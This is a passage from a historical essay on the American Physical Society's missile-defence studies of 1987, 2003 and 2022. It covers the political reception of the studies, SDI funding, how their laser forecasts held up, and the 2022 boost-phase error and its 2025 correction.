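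Avizonis was right about the physics, but many things that are consistent with the laws of physics are impractical, such as a bridge across the Atlantic. He and the more pessimistic readers were mostly answering different questions. The lack of a fundamental obstacle was a good reason to continue research, but most of the necessary information was missing, which was a good reason not to commit to building anything. A reader could accept the whole report and hold both views, as Avizonis more or less did.

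Some of SDI's supporters argued that the study had missed the point. Senator Pete Wilson of California called it "largely irrelevant", because the first generation of defences would use kinetic-energy weapons. Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that other supporters made the opposite complaint, that the panel had interpreted its subject too broadly. Wilson was right that the panel had not assessed interceptor rockets. But "largely irrelevant" goes too far, because the first interceptors would also have been on satellites, and the panel had considered at length how an enemy might destroy satellites.

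Both complaints appear in the first response from the Heritage Foundation, the conservative research institute. Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, granted that the study was "basically good physics--as far as it goes". He objected that it ignored kinetic-energy weapons, and that the panel should not have called a defence's survival "highly questionable" without a serious analysis of the Soviet threat and of military tactics. The charge that it lacked such an analysis is unfair, because the report has one chapter on Soviet missiles and possible countermeasures and another on survival, which covers decoys, manoeuvring, armour and space mines. Holmes's paper is dated 24 April, the day after the 424-page report came out. He said both that SDI's scientists had long expected some beam weapons to take at least ten years and that the panel had failed to substantiate its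 own estimate of the time needed.

Four weeks later Holmes's tone had changed completely. *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (Holmes, 1987) called the evidence against the report a "damning indictment" and urged the APS to withdraw it and start again. In the interim, Wood and Canavan had published their list of alleged errors, which Holmes adopted before the panel had replied. Withdrawal would have been a strange remedy, since the panel corrected its one clear mistake, the chemical laser's power, in the journal version in July. SDIO had more to lose from the report than Heritage did, but never asked for its withdrawal in its public comments.

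### The Council's own statement

Holmes also criticised a statement on SDI that the APS Council had adopted on 24 April, the day after the study's release. The statement began with half a page of the panel's findings, after which the Council said it had "a public responsibility" to express concerns that went beyond beam weapons. The Council warned that if even a very small percentage of nuclear weapons got through a defence, they would cause more death and suffering than the world had ever seen. It thought an effective, reliable and survivable defence was probably decades away, "if ever", and that building prototypes or deploying parts of the system too soon risked enormous waste. It concluded that SDI should not be a controlling factor in security planning or arms control, and that there should be "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components".

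The Council based its conclusion on "the large gap between current technology and the advanced levels required", but the panel had measured that gap for beam weapons, and the components that anyone hoped to deploy early were interceptor rockets. The accompanying press release added to the problem by describing beams as the main weapons of SDI. Four days earlier, George Pake, whose committee had checked the study, had written to the Council that SDIO was now emphasising kinetic-energy weapons in the short term. Physics Today published his letter in its May issue.

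Sidney Drell had just made a technical case against deploying the rockets. In his speech as retiring president on 21 April, he broke his long silence on SDI at society meetings and attacked the "early deployment push". He argued that an attacker would need to destroy only the satellites over its launch sites, perhaps a tenth of the total, while the United States would have to protect all of them. The attacker would also need less energy to send a warhead up to a satellite's altitude than the United States had needed to put an interceptor into orbit there. He thought the interceptors would have to shrink from many hundreds of pounds to a few tens before the idea had any practical value. The Council could have published an argument like this or commissioned a study of it, but it gave its verdict on early deployment without discussing the rockets.

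Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who by then chaired SDI's science advisory committee, told Republican members of the House on 19 May that scientific societies serve science and the nation best when they avoid political positions on national issues. He said scientists have other ways to express political views. He also said that the study's summary was gloomier than its technical chapters, and that the Council's statement was "twice removed from the technical facts".

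Seitz's position in the programme gave him an interest in the outcome, and he was politically active himself. In a later exchange with the society's Robert Park, Seitz wrote in *The APS Report* that he had urged Congress to authorise a new research centre to support SDI. But he was acting as an individual, which his principle allowed. He damaged his case much more by comparing the society's conduct with the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis and with Soviet genetics. Scientists in those countries were bending to the state, whereas the Council was disagreeing with its own government.

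The objection to a physics society taking positions on policy is harder to dismiss. Admittedly, a society that never comments on policy may leave the public to draw obviously wrong conclusions from its technical work, and the Council evidently thought silence would be irresponsible while the government was considering early deployment. Most members in the 1986 random survey held similar views. But the minority had joined a physics society, and physics could not settle how much weight SDI should have in arms control. Wood and Canavan added that only a vote of the full membership could commit the society to a policy. The Council did present its conclusion as its own judgement, although the heading named the American Physical Society as the issuer.

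### Did the statement damage the study?

SDIO quickly pointed out that the Council had not consulted at least several of the panel's members, and said that the Council's statement clearly exceeded the scope of the study. Panel members confirmed the second point in an open letter to the society's president, Val Fitch, signed by fourteen of the seventeen people on the study group's list. Avizonis and colleagues objected to finding their results on the same page as the Council's views "on matters neither we nor they studied", though they did not dispute its right to an opinion. The signers included both chairmen and several university physicists, so the protest did not come from the weapons laboratories alone.

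Richard Wilson, the Harvard physicist who had led the 1985 reactor study, thought the Council should have waited six months before issuing its statement, so that people could read the report first. Fitch's reply was partly an apology. He said the Council had discussed a statement at every meeting for more than two years and had always decided to wait for the study. The Council met infrequently, and one of its meetings happened to fall just after the Pentagon cleared the report. He conceded that it might have been better not to restate the panel's findings, and that the timing may have made it easier for people to discredit the report. The Council could easily have met both objections by leaving out the findings and holding the statement back for a few weeks. Waiting the full six months would have done real harm if the government had committed itself to deployment in the meantime.

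Fitch doubted that the statement had done much harm, because he had seen only one reference to it in the press, by Flora Lewis in the New York Times of 7 July. Wilson had also noticed that several of his contacts in Washington were paying attention to the report and ignoring the statement.

Some scientists did confuse the Council's statement with the study, however. SAILDART (1987), an archive of computer files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, contains an unsigned draft letter to Fitch from December 1987. In it, a group of scientists wrote that some of them had taken the Council's conclusions for scientific consequences of the study, and that the panel's unanimity had impressed them. They were "taken aback" when fourteen of the panel's members protested. They asked the Council to separate the conclusions that depended only on physics and engineering from those its members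 had reached as citizens, a sensible request that the Council could have met in its original statement. The draft shows the views of only a few people, who may never have sent it. But their mistake was easy to make, because the full report cost members $50 and ran to more than 400 pages, while the statement fitted on one.

The statement also gave critics a new argument. Wood and Canavan said that it raised questions about the Council's objectivity on the entire issue, including how it had chosen and supervised the panel. Holmes used it to question how the society had conducted the study. On this evidence, the statement reduced the study's credibility, though probably not by much. Holmes had already called the study flawed by the day the Council acted, and the critics spent most of their effort on the calculations. The Council gained very little from the statement, since hardly anyone in the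 press noticed it.

### On Capitol Hill

Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, began the attack in the House of Representatives on 6 May with a letter to his colleagues. Under the heading "Falsehood flies on falcon's wings / While truth shuffles along in wooden shoes", he called the report "egregiously flawed". He attached a National Review column that he said drew on Canavan's paper. The column made claims about the electrical power of satellites that Physics Today considered greatly exaggerated, but most members would have had no way to judge them.

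Seitz and Wood spoke on 19 May to the House Republican Research Committee, a party group with no authority over legislation. Holmes described the session as a hearing, but Physics Today called it a briefing for the press and "a scattering of Republican members". The session gave the critics publicity and a place in the Congressional Record, and they used it to question the panel's fairness as well as its arithmetic.

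The argument then became more technical. In June the panel sent Congress its answers to ten of the disputed points. Representative Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania and 50 colleagues asked Canavan to respond. According to Canavan and colleagues, Physics Today printed substantially the same response in November, so much of that debate between physicists began as advice to politicians. Few of the 51 could have calculated how small a spot a laser would make at 2,000 km, but they could see which points each side defended and which it quietly dropped, which was more than Hyde's letter or the May briefing had offered them.

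Some of this reached a formal hearing on 15 September, the last of three days of hearings on SDI that year by two panels of the House Armed Services Committee. The committee published all three days together in *SDI program* (1988). By Canavan's account, one subject of the September hearing was the APS panel's disputed assumption of a single ground laser, so at least part of the argument by then was about engineering.

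The study came out too late to affect the House Armed Services Committee's main work for the year, the annual defence authorisation bill. GovInfo's *Committee on Armed Services (House)*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists four meetings on the bill between 31 March and 8 April, and the committee's report on it under 21 April. The study was published two days later. SDIO's Louis Marquet had announced at the end of January that it was about to appear, which would have been in time. Whatever the reasons for the Pentagon's delay, members who wanted to use the published study had to do so in the later stages of the budget debate.

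## Did the report change policy, and was its forecast right?

The study could first have affected the budget for fiscal year 1988, which began in October 1987. Congress cut the SDI request for that year by $1.6 billion. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-12* lists funding totals for SDIO, the agency's predecessor.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Shortfall |
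|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 36% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 21% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 30% |

These totals show no sign of a turning point in 1987. Congress cut $1.6 billion from the previous year's request while the panel's report was still in security review.

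Beam weapons did eventually lose most of their funding. According to the General Accounting Office's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), SDIO's annual funding for directed energy peaked at $827 million in fiscal 1988 and fell to $162 million in 1993. Its share of SDI's budget fell from about 23% to about 4%, while the total budget rose slightly. Funding for nuclear-driven weapons, such as the X-ray laser, also fell after 1988. *Arms Race* gives their budget as $350 million in both 1987 and 1988, $330 million in 1989 and $220 million in 1990.

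The budget for beam weapons reached its highest level in fiscal 1988, when it should have fallen if the study had turned Congress against them. The totals can't rule out that it would have risen further without the study. But Congress had already been restricting funding for beam weapons before it could read the report. Frank Conahan (1991), in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, said that nearly half of the 1987 shortfall fell on directed energy.

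### Other reasons to cut

SDIO had its own reasons to spend less on beams. It already favoured interceptor rockets, which had to be ready, along with their sensors, for the deployment decision. According to Conahan, when the 1991 budget came in 36% below the request, SDIO cancelled Starlab to keep the other systems on schedule. It had already spent $600 million on Starlab, a space experiment in tracking and pointing. It also cut back the free-electron laser after building a $72.4 million facility for it.

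Congress was under pressure to reduce the federal deficit, and many members wanted to hold SDI to a strict reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned space-based defences. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping limited strikes from any source, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. GAO gave these events as the reason beam weapons lost priority. A second GAO review from 1993, *Ballistic Missile Defense: Evolution and Current Issues*, attributed the changes in SDI's plans to improved technology, a lack of funding and world events.

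A 1987 newspaper clipping in the Reagan Library (2025) gives some idea of how the APS study was seen at the time. It mentions the study as background to a report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, which calculated that the United States would need many more interceptors in orbit than the government had planned. The reporter thought the Livermore report could have a devastating political impact. Giving it more weight than the APS study seems reasonable, because the government could more easily accept a finding that lasers needed more research than a finding that the interceptors wouldn't work.

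Val Fitch predicted in a letter quoted by Physics Today that the study would make "an important contribution to the formulation of policy". Showing that it did would require something like a committee report or a budget official's memo that cited the study as the reason for a decision. Budget totals can't show this, and Conahan didn't mention the study in his review of SDI's first seven years. The study's most plausible effect was a small one, making early promises about beam weapons harder to defend at a time when SDIO had mostly stopped making such promises.

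### Scoring the forecast

The panel could not foresee a substantial beam weapon in a missile defence before 2000, and none was deployed by then. The forecast was right by a wide margin. Welch and Hermann (2007), in *Directed Energy Weapons*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, found that years of investment had not produced a single operational high-energy laser. *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons*, by Sayler, DiMascio and colleagues (2024), reports that the United States deployed its first in 2014 on a ship, the USS Ponce, but that laser was not for stopping ballistic missiles.

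The panel's forecast was better than that of its main critics, Wood and Canavan, who had thought an effective defence reasonably likely within a decade. But its success is only weak evidence that the panel's calculations were right, because anyone who knew the history of beam weapons and none of the physics could also have predicted that they wouldn't be deployed by 2000. Beam weapons already had a long record of disappointment. Welch and Hermann recall that in the early 1970s the Air Force cancelled a short-range air-to-air missile partly because it expected fighter aircraft to carry lasers soon. More than 30 years later there was little prospect of such a laser.

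The panel's forecast that any decision would need a decade of research is a better test, because SDIO had a competing timetable. Its 1984 plan called for about $5.7 billion of research on beam weapons so that the Pentagon could decide between 1990 and 1992 whether to begin full demonstrations. In 1993, SDIO told GAO that it still needed four years and $777 million to reach that point for the chemical laser, the particle beam and the tracking system. That would have been 1997, a decade after the APS report. GAO suspected that the work would take longer, because SDIO had requested only $103 million for all its beam research in 1994.

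Even this decision was easier than the one the panel had in mind, because SDIO would only have been deciding whether to pay for demonstrations. For the chemical laser, these would have cost $400 million on the ground and another $370 million for an optional test in orbit. The panel was asking when anyone would know whether the weapons could be effective and survive an attack, and finding that out would have taken longer.

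The panel's estimate of a decade therefore looks about right, or somewhat short. But the panel had assumed intensive research, and research was no longer intensive after 1990, so nobody can say how much physicists would have known by 1997 if SDIO had kept spending $827 million a year.

### The chemical laser gets its missile

The panel had doubted that the most powerful chemical laser of 1987 could be made much larger. SDIO was developing a different design, Alpha, for use in space. In tests between 1990 and 1992, Alpha produced a megawatt-range beam of the quality the 1984 plan required. SDIO said engineers could scale it directly to weapon power. SDIO also built a 4-metre mirror from seven adjustable segments, but finished two years late and spent $28 million instead of about $16 million.

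This was real progress, but a large gap remained. If Alpha's power was 1 MW, the laser with the new mirror would have been at best 1/125 as bright as the panel's 20 MW laser with a 10-metre mirror. The power accounts for a factor of 20 and the mirror's area for about six. By then, however, the requirement had also fallen, because SDIO was preparing for limited strikes and thought a mirror much smaller than 10 metres would be enough. The Pentagon never put such a weapon in orbit, and by 2007 it had effectively abandoned the Space-Based Laser, according to Welch and Hermann.

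The Air Force had more success with its Airborne Laser, a chemical iodine laser carried in a Boeing 747 and intended to shoot down missiles during their boost phase. By 2007 it had an iodine laser in the megawatt range, about 200 times as powerful as the best of 1987. The panel had estimated that iodine lasers needed an improvement of at least 100,000 times. But a laser on an aircraft a few hundred kilometres from its target needs far less power than the panel's designs did, so an iodine laser could become a weapon of some kind without coming near the panel's requirement.

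The Airborne Laser took much longer than its managers expected. In December 2001, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that officials expected the laser to shoot down a Scud-type missile in 2003. Six years later, Welch and Hermann found that the demonstration had slipped almost a year for every year that had passed. In February 2010, the laser destroyed a liquid-fuelled missile in its boost phase off the coast of California. Two more attempts that year failed. The Pentagon ended the programme in late 2011 after spending about $5 billion.

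Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, had told Congress in May 2009 that the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times as powerful to fire from a useful distance. He said that with its existing power, the aircraft would have to circle inside Iran to hit an Iranian missile. That much extra power would extend the range by a factor of only about five, before any additional losses in the air. The 2010 test showed that a laser could destroy a rising missile, but the panel had been more doubtful that one could do so from far enough away, which the Airborne Laser never achieved.

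### A different kind of laser

Chemical lasers were too large and needed too many supplies for most military uses, so the Pentagon turned to solid-state lasers, which run on electricity and produce their light in a crystal or glass fibre. In 1987 hardly anyone expected solid-state lasers to matter, and the APS report has no section on them. Hecht (2019) wrote in *A “Star Wars” sequel?*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that high-energy versions were "not available in the Reagan era". The panel had argued that nobody can schedule inventions, and the history of its own list of candidates supports that.

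Forecasts for solid-state lasers were also too optimistic. Shortly before the Pentagon's 2004 budget came out, Air & Space Forces Magazine forecast that some laser weapons would be operational before 2010. In 2007, Welch and Hermann projected that solid-state lasers would have close to a hundredth of the power of chemical lasers in the near term.

Feasible laser power had risen by July 2024, when Sayler and colleagues put it at around 150 kilowatts. The Pentagon was aiming for 500 kilowatts by fiscal 2025 and a megawatt by fiscal 2026. Its planners thought that about 100 kilowatts could deal with drones, rockets and mortar shells, that about 300 kilowatts could deal with small boats and with cruise missiles flying across the beam, and that a megawatt might be enough for ballistic missiles. Experts disagreed about whether lasers were a practical or affordable way to intercept missiles during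 boost.

A 150-kilowatt solid-state laser produces less than a hundredth of the 20 MW that the panel wanted from a chemical laser in orbit. But solid-state lasers typically have a wavelength of about 1 micrometre, compared with 2.7 for the chemical laser, which makes them about seven times as bright for the same power and mirror. With a perfect beam and a 10-metre mirror, a 150-kilowatt laser would have about one-eighteenth of the brightness the panel wanted, and a 1 MW laser would have more than a third.

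That comparison makes the newer lasers look better than they are, because nobody has put one in orbit with a 10-metre mirror. The lasers Hecht described were being tested against rockets, mortars and drones at distances of hundreds of metres or more, while the panel was considering 2,000 km. If the power and the mirror stay the same, a perfectly focused beam is four million times less intense at 2,000 km than at 1 km. Lasers have become useful weapons mainly because people now use them against targets that are much closer and easier to damage.

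### Did the money run out first?

Supporters of beam weapons can accept all this and still argue that the forecast came true only because Congress and the Pentagon stopped paying. They have some good evidence. Even before SDI, GAO's *DOD's Space-Based Laser Program* (1982) called work on space lasers "funding-limited". Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation complained that Congress had appropriated only $44 million of the $150 million requested over two years for Zenith Star, a space laser experiment that SDIO had once hoped to launch in 1990. SDIO also stopped all its major space tracking experiments early because it lacked the money.

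One way to test this argument is to compare the results of projects that got their planned funding with those of projects that didn't. GAO's 1993 review has the figures, but SDIO itself judged which goals it had met, and GAO did not check those judgments.

| Project | Planned in 1984 | Allocated through 1993 | Share of plan | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser in space | $1,121 million | $873 million | 78% | 3 of 4 |
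| Ground-based lasers | $1,721 million | $1,244 million | 72% | 1 of 5 |
| Neutral particle beam | $747 million | $794 million | 106% | 4 of 8 |
| Tracking and pointing | $1,298 million | $1,584 million | 122% | 2 of 4 |

The chemical laser made the most progress with less money than planned, while the particle beam received all its planned funding and met only half its goals, so it is hard to blame Congress for the particle beam's shortfall. It missed the most important goal, a powerful beam that engineers could scale up to a weapon. In 1987 SDIO lowered its target energy for a test accelerator from 50 million electronvolts to 24 million. By 1993 the machine had reached 3.2 million, far below the 250 million that the panel preferred for a weapon.

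The table isn't conclusive, though. SDIO spread the money over nine years instead of about six, and inflation and delays reduced what it could buy. The tracking project's large total includes the $600 million for Starlab, which SDIO abandoned partly because the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had delayed its launch by nearly three years. Counting goals also gives hard and easy ones equal weight.

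Technical problems probably ended SDIO's excimer laser project, while the free-electron laser ran out of money before anyone could find out whether it would work. SDIO dropped the excimer laser in 1989, after spending $169 million, because it had technical trouble in tests, used electricity inefficiently and had a wavelength so short that it was difficult to send through the air. In the same year, SDIO ended contracts for the free-electron laser's site and beam director because it lacked funds. In 1993 it estimated that it could resolve the free-electron laser's remaining physics and engineering problems in 30 months for $63 million, but the Army, which was taking over the project, gave it no money for 1994.

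The Airborne Laser is the best evidence against the argument that lack of funding held back directed-energy weapons. Welch and Hermann called it well funded, and in 2007 it received more than half of the Pentagon's investment in directed energy. It was still years late, and its range was far too short to be useful. Steady funding was not enough for this project, though we can't infer from one aircraft what a satellite would have achieved with the same money.

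Money and physics are also difficult to separate because governments spend less on things they think won't work. Missile defence as a whole was short of money only briefly. Its annual budget passed $7 billion in 2002, about twice what SDI had received in 1988, and *The Long, Sad History of Weapons in Space* (Cirincione, 2024) put the total that Congress had authorised since 1983 at more than $415 billion. The government could have spent more of that on lasers. More recently, Congress has sometimes been keener on lasers than the Pentagon has. The Missile Defense Agency requested nothing for its laser demonstration programme in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, but Congress gave it $39 million in 2022 and $16 million in 2023.

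## What happened when the same society reviewed missile defence again?

By the time the APS took up missile defence again, the United States had a more modest aim than stopping a massive Soviet attack. A 1999 law called for a defence against the few missiles that a country such as North Korea, Iran or Iraq might have. In the autumn of 2000 the society asked an advisory committee under Frederick Lamb, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, whether it could contribute anything useful. Lamb writes in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* that the committee noticed growing interest in boost-phase defence but little information about its technical requirements. The society set up a study group, which Lamb and Daniel Kleppner of MIT chaired.

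### Counting seconds

The new panel asked whether anything could stop an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) while its engines were still burning. It considered interceptor rockets on land, at sea, on aircraft and in orbit, as well as the Airborne Laser. Unlike the 1987 panel, which had mostly calculated brightness, it mostly calculated time.

In the panel's models, a liquid-fuelled ICBM burned for 240 seconds and a solid-fuelled one for 170. The defence would need 45 to 65 seconds to detect the launch and work out where the missile was going. That left an interceptor less than 170 seconds to reach a liquid-fuelled missile and less than 120 to reach a solid-fuelled one, so the defence could fire only once, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003). A collision might also wreck the booster but leave the warhead intact, travelling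 at whatever speed it had reached. Boese reported in *Study Casts Doubt on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* that the interceptor might have to arrive up to 40 seconds earlier to keep the warhead off American soil.

Interceptors would generally have to start within 400 to 1,000 km of the point where they would hit the missile. Covering 1,000 km in 170 seconds means averaging almost 6 km per second from a standing start, so the panel said they would need top speeds of 6 to 10 km per second. An ICBM reaches only 7 or 8 km per second. Interceptors in orbit could get closer, but they keep moving along their orbits, so the United States would need 1,000 or more to be sure of having one in range of a single missile. Launching them would require five to ten times the country's existing launch rate.

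The panel concluded that defending the whole country against liquid-fuelled missiles "may be technically feasible", but with faster interceptors than those usually proposed. It found no viable concept for defending against solid-fuelled missiles in the foreseeable future. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea and Iran could have solid-fuelled ICBMs within a decade. The panel saw no way to deploy an effective boost-phase defence in less than ten years, so the defence might be obsolete by the time it was deployed.

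North Korea first flew a solid-fuelled ICBM in April 2023, twenty years after the study, so the intelligence estimate was far too early. But North Korea had no ICBM of any kind until 2017, so a boost-phase defence begun in 2003 might have had only about six years of facing just liquid-fuelled ICBMs, which it could stop.

The panel thought the Airborne Laser might disable a liquid-fuelled ICBM from as far away as 600 km, but that figure assumed the aircraft would perform as designed. The finished aircraft never came close to a useful range. This overestimate favoured missile defence, which is some evidence against the old complaint that the society's errors always made missile defence look worse.

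### A careful report that arrived late

The APS had told the panel to take no position on whether deployment was wise. At the press conference a reporter asked whether the money for boost-phase defence was being wasted, and the panel's leaders declined to answer. The society seemed to have learned from 1987. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported that Lamb and other members then spent considerable time briefing congressional aides from both parties, the State Department and defence institutions.

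Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment called the study an "overwhelming and devastating critique". The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency replied that boost-phase technology still had great potential as one layer of a defence. Its spokesman, Rick Lehner, told Boese there was no reason to believe the agency couldn't develop a fast enough interceptor. His claim was compatible with the panel's findings on liquid-fuelled missiles but did not address solid-fuelled ones.

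Peter Zimmerman, who advised Senate Democrats on science, admired the report but wished it had come sooner. He said the Democrats, who had controlled the Senate until the November 2002 election, would have held hearings. By July 2003 the next year's budget was nearly settled. Physics Today's *Boost Intercept Study Completed* (2003) reported that the study took more than two and a half years. The panel had added space-based interceptors and the laser to its initial plan, and had found that it needed to do a lot of original research.

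One press comment collected by the American Physical Society was that it might be "no coincidence" that the Pentagon suspended boost-phase work soon after the study's release. Lamb argued years later that the study had helped draw sceptical attention to systems the government eventually cancelled. Both claims are plausible, but they are based on timing. About $540 million of the $600 million requested for boost-phase work in 2004 was for the Airborne Laser, which continued until 2011.

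Experts also challenged the calculations. *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues*, a 2004 exchange of letters in Physics Today, includes an objection that real solid-fuelled missiles burn for 180 seconds rather than 170, and the panel's reply that the extra ten seconds would extend an interceptor's range by only 40 km. In the same exchange, Michael Levi (2004) praised the study as the deepest public examination of the subject but thought it overstated its case. He questioned whether the defence had to wait for a fairly precise track before firing, since that wait used up much of the available time. His question was reasonable, because an interceptor can launch on a rough estimate and correct its course later. But in 2012 a National Academies panel agreed with the APS, finding that committing interceptors any earlier would be counterproductive.

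Richard Garwin largely agreed with the panel on the physics but complained about emphasis. He had spoken for the Union of Concerned Scientists against SDI, and in 1999 he had proposed that the United States put very fast interceptors on cargo ships near North Korea, each weighing 40,000 pounds and reaching about 8 km per second. In his 2022 talk *Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean Hwasong-15 Launched Against the United States*, he called the APS work an "excellent technical study" but was exasperated by its remark that interceptors would have to be larger than those usually proposed, because his already were. The press had mostly reported the bad news.

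### The error of 2022

Lamb also chaired the next study, which the APS published in February 2022. His co-chairs were James Wells, a particle physicist at the University of Michigan, and Laura Grego, who was at MIT on leave from the Union of Concerned Scientists. The panel asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean ICBM, or ten launched in quick succession, during the next 15 years. The study mostly drew on existing public documents, but its section on boost-phase defence, which contained the mistakes, offered a new analysis, as Thomas (2022) noted in *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable*.

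The panel had concluded that every boost-phase system would "be unable to defend the entire continental United States", according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against 'realistic' ICBM threats* (2022). One of those systems was Airborne Patrol, which Garwin and Theodore Postol had proposed in 2017 and 2018. Drones would circle over international waters near North Korea and fire interceptors at any liquid-fuelled ICBM that took off. Garwin and Postol found that the panel's results for a 5 km per second interceptor actually described one that could not reach 4 km per second. They showed the discrepancy to congressional staff and at least one member of Congress on 27 May 2022.

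A rough calculation shows why this mattered. The defence could fire about 65 seconds after launch and would want to hit the missile by 260 seconds, which gives the interceptor 195 seconds. If it accelerates steadily for 50 seconds and then coasts, it covers

distance ≈ top speed × (195 − 25) seconds

or about 850 km at 5 km per second and 680 km at 4. The mislabelled interceptor therefore lost at least 170 km of reach. The drones have to stay 100 to 200 km off the coast to avoid North Korean air defences, so a loss of that size could eliminate the whole area in which they could safely wait. As with the chemical laser in 1987, the error made a defence look harder than it was.

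*American Physical Society's response* (2023), a post on LLNL The True Story, an anonymous blog about the Livermore laboratory, contains the society's statement. Nine independent experts had reviewed the report, and the APS Council had approved it. After confirming two errors in the boost-phase section, the society took the entire report off its website, notified key staff in Congress and the executive branch, and recruited another expert to check the revision. It publicly acknowledged on 19 September that the errors had downplayed the new plan's effectiveness, as The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022) reported. Garwin's account explains only the mislabelled speed.

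The statement doesn't explain how nine reviewers missed the errors. They probably missed them because it is hard to tell from a finished map that a speed has been matched to the wrong trajectory. A reviewer would have had to recalculate the interceptor's flight, or at least do the rough sum above and compare it with the scale. The result also agreed with the 2003 study and with the National Academies' advice in 2012 to spend nothing more on boost-phase defence, so nobody had much reason to recheck it. Wood and Canavan had pointed out the same weakness in 1987.

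Garwin and Postol had a reason to recheck the result, because the panel had rejected their design. In 2000 they had helped write a long technical study of how decoys and other countermeasures could defeat the planned American system, so they were hardly partisans of missile defence. They had an interest in this result and the knowledge to test it, which is a strong argument for showing a draft to the people whose proposals it rejects.

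The APS handled the error more openly than the one in 1987, but slowly. Almost four months passed between the briefing in Congress and the public admission, and the corrected report did not appear until February 2025.

### What the correction changed

The reissued *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2022, revised 2025) reverses part of the original conclusion. Interceptors launched from drones and capable of 5 km per second could reach a Hwasong-15, North Korea's liquid-fuelled ICBM, early enough, even one heading for Boston, the harder of the two example targets. Under favourable assumptions, "a system like this could defend the entire continental United States".

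Those assumptions are demanding, because they require the interceptors to fire almost automatically and North Korean air defences to reach no more than 100 km out to sea. If the air defences reached 200 km, the safe area would nearly disappear. North Korea claims a range of 160 km for one of its air-defence missiles and may have older Soviet ones that reach 250 km or more, so 100 km looks optimistic. Pausing for 30 seconds to decide whether to fire would reduce the interceptors' reach by another 120 km.

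Garwin also objected to the 260-second deadline, which keeps warheads from falling on Alaska. A missile aimed at Boston would still fall short of the United States if the defence hit it at 285 seconds, and he regarded the choice between the two deadlines as a matter of policy rather than physics. He was right, but the extra time would help less than it seems. The interceptor can fly 125 km farther in those 25 seconds, but it is chasing the missile from behind, and the missile, by then travelling at about 6 km per second, moves some 150 km farther away.

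By the time the society published the correction, a new North Korean missile had made it less important. North Korea had never tested a solid-fuelled ICBM when Garwin spoke in October 2022, but it flew one, the Hwasong-18, three times in 2023. The missile burns for about 170 seconds, and the defence would have to hit it within 145 seconds to protect Boston. By the same rough sum, a 5 km per second interceptor would cover only about 375 km in the time available. Lamb and colleagues found no safe place from which an interceptor could reach the missile in time. So Garwin and Postol were right about the missiles North Korea had in 2022, but by 2025 it could attack with one that their drones could not stop.

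The correction left the estimates for space-based interceptors unchanged. The 2022 panel had already estimated that it would take 400 interceptors to counter one liquid-fuelled missile, 4,000 to counter ten, and 1,600 to counter one solid-fuelled missile. The reissue has a fuller set of estimates.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire at once | With 30 seconds to decide |
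|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Defending against the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 takes four times as many interceptors as defending against the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, because they have about half as much flying time. An interceptor has 120 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18 and 220 to reach a Hwasong-15. It loses about 20 seconds getting up to speed in each case, so against the Hwasong-18 it can reach only half as far and cover a quarter of the area.

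All these figures are minimums because they assume perfectly reliable interceptors and leave Alaska and the northernmost American cities undefended. The figure of 400 for a single Hwasong-15 is lower than the 2003 figure of a thousand or more partly because the Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, almost 50 seconds longer than the liquid-fuelled missile in the earlier model.

Lamb and colleagues discussed lasers only briefly. They expected that no laser on an aircraft, drone or satellite would be able to destroy an ICBM during its boost phase within 15 years. Jon Hill, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, had said in 2020 that he thought such a weapon was "pretty far away".

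### The defence that already exists

The United States has one system to protect its mainland from ICBMs, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to collide with warheads in space. When Lamb and colleagues reviewed the system, the interceptors had destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. The group judged that the system might cope with one or two missiles with simple decoys, but would remain unreliable against anything harder for the next 15 years.

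Their main reason was the difficulty of telling warheads from decoys, which had also worried the 1987 panel. An attacker can hide the warhead inside a balloon that looks like the empty ones around it. Commanders would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not rule out, so 44 interceptors would cover about nine to eleven objects. Ten missiles, each carrying one warhead and one convincing decoy, would present twenty objects. A nuclear explosion at high altitude could also blind the radars.

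The Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 version of these findings. Its spokesman, Robert Carver, told Breaking Defense that the system had destroyed both ICBM-range targets it had faced in realistic tests since 2017, and that both had used countermeasures. Those successes are real, but a system that worked only half the time would pass two tests in a row one time in four. The Pentagon's testing office also credited the system with a demonstrated ability to stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. That verdict is close to the panel's, and the two differ mainly on whether North Korea's decoys would be simple.

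### Who was judging

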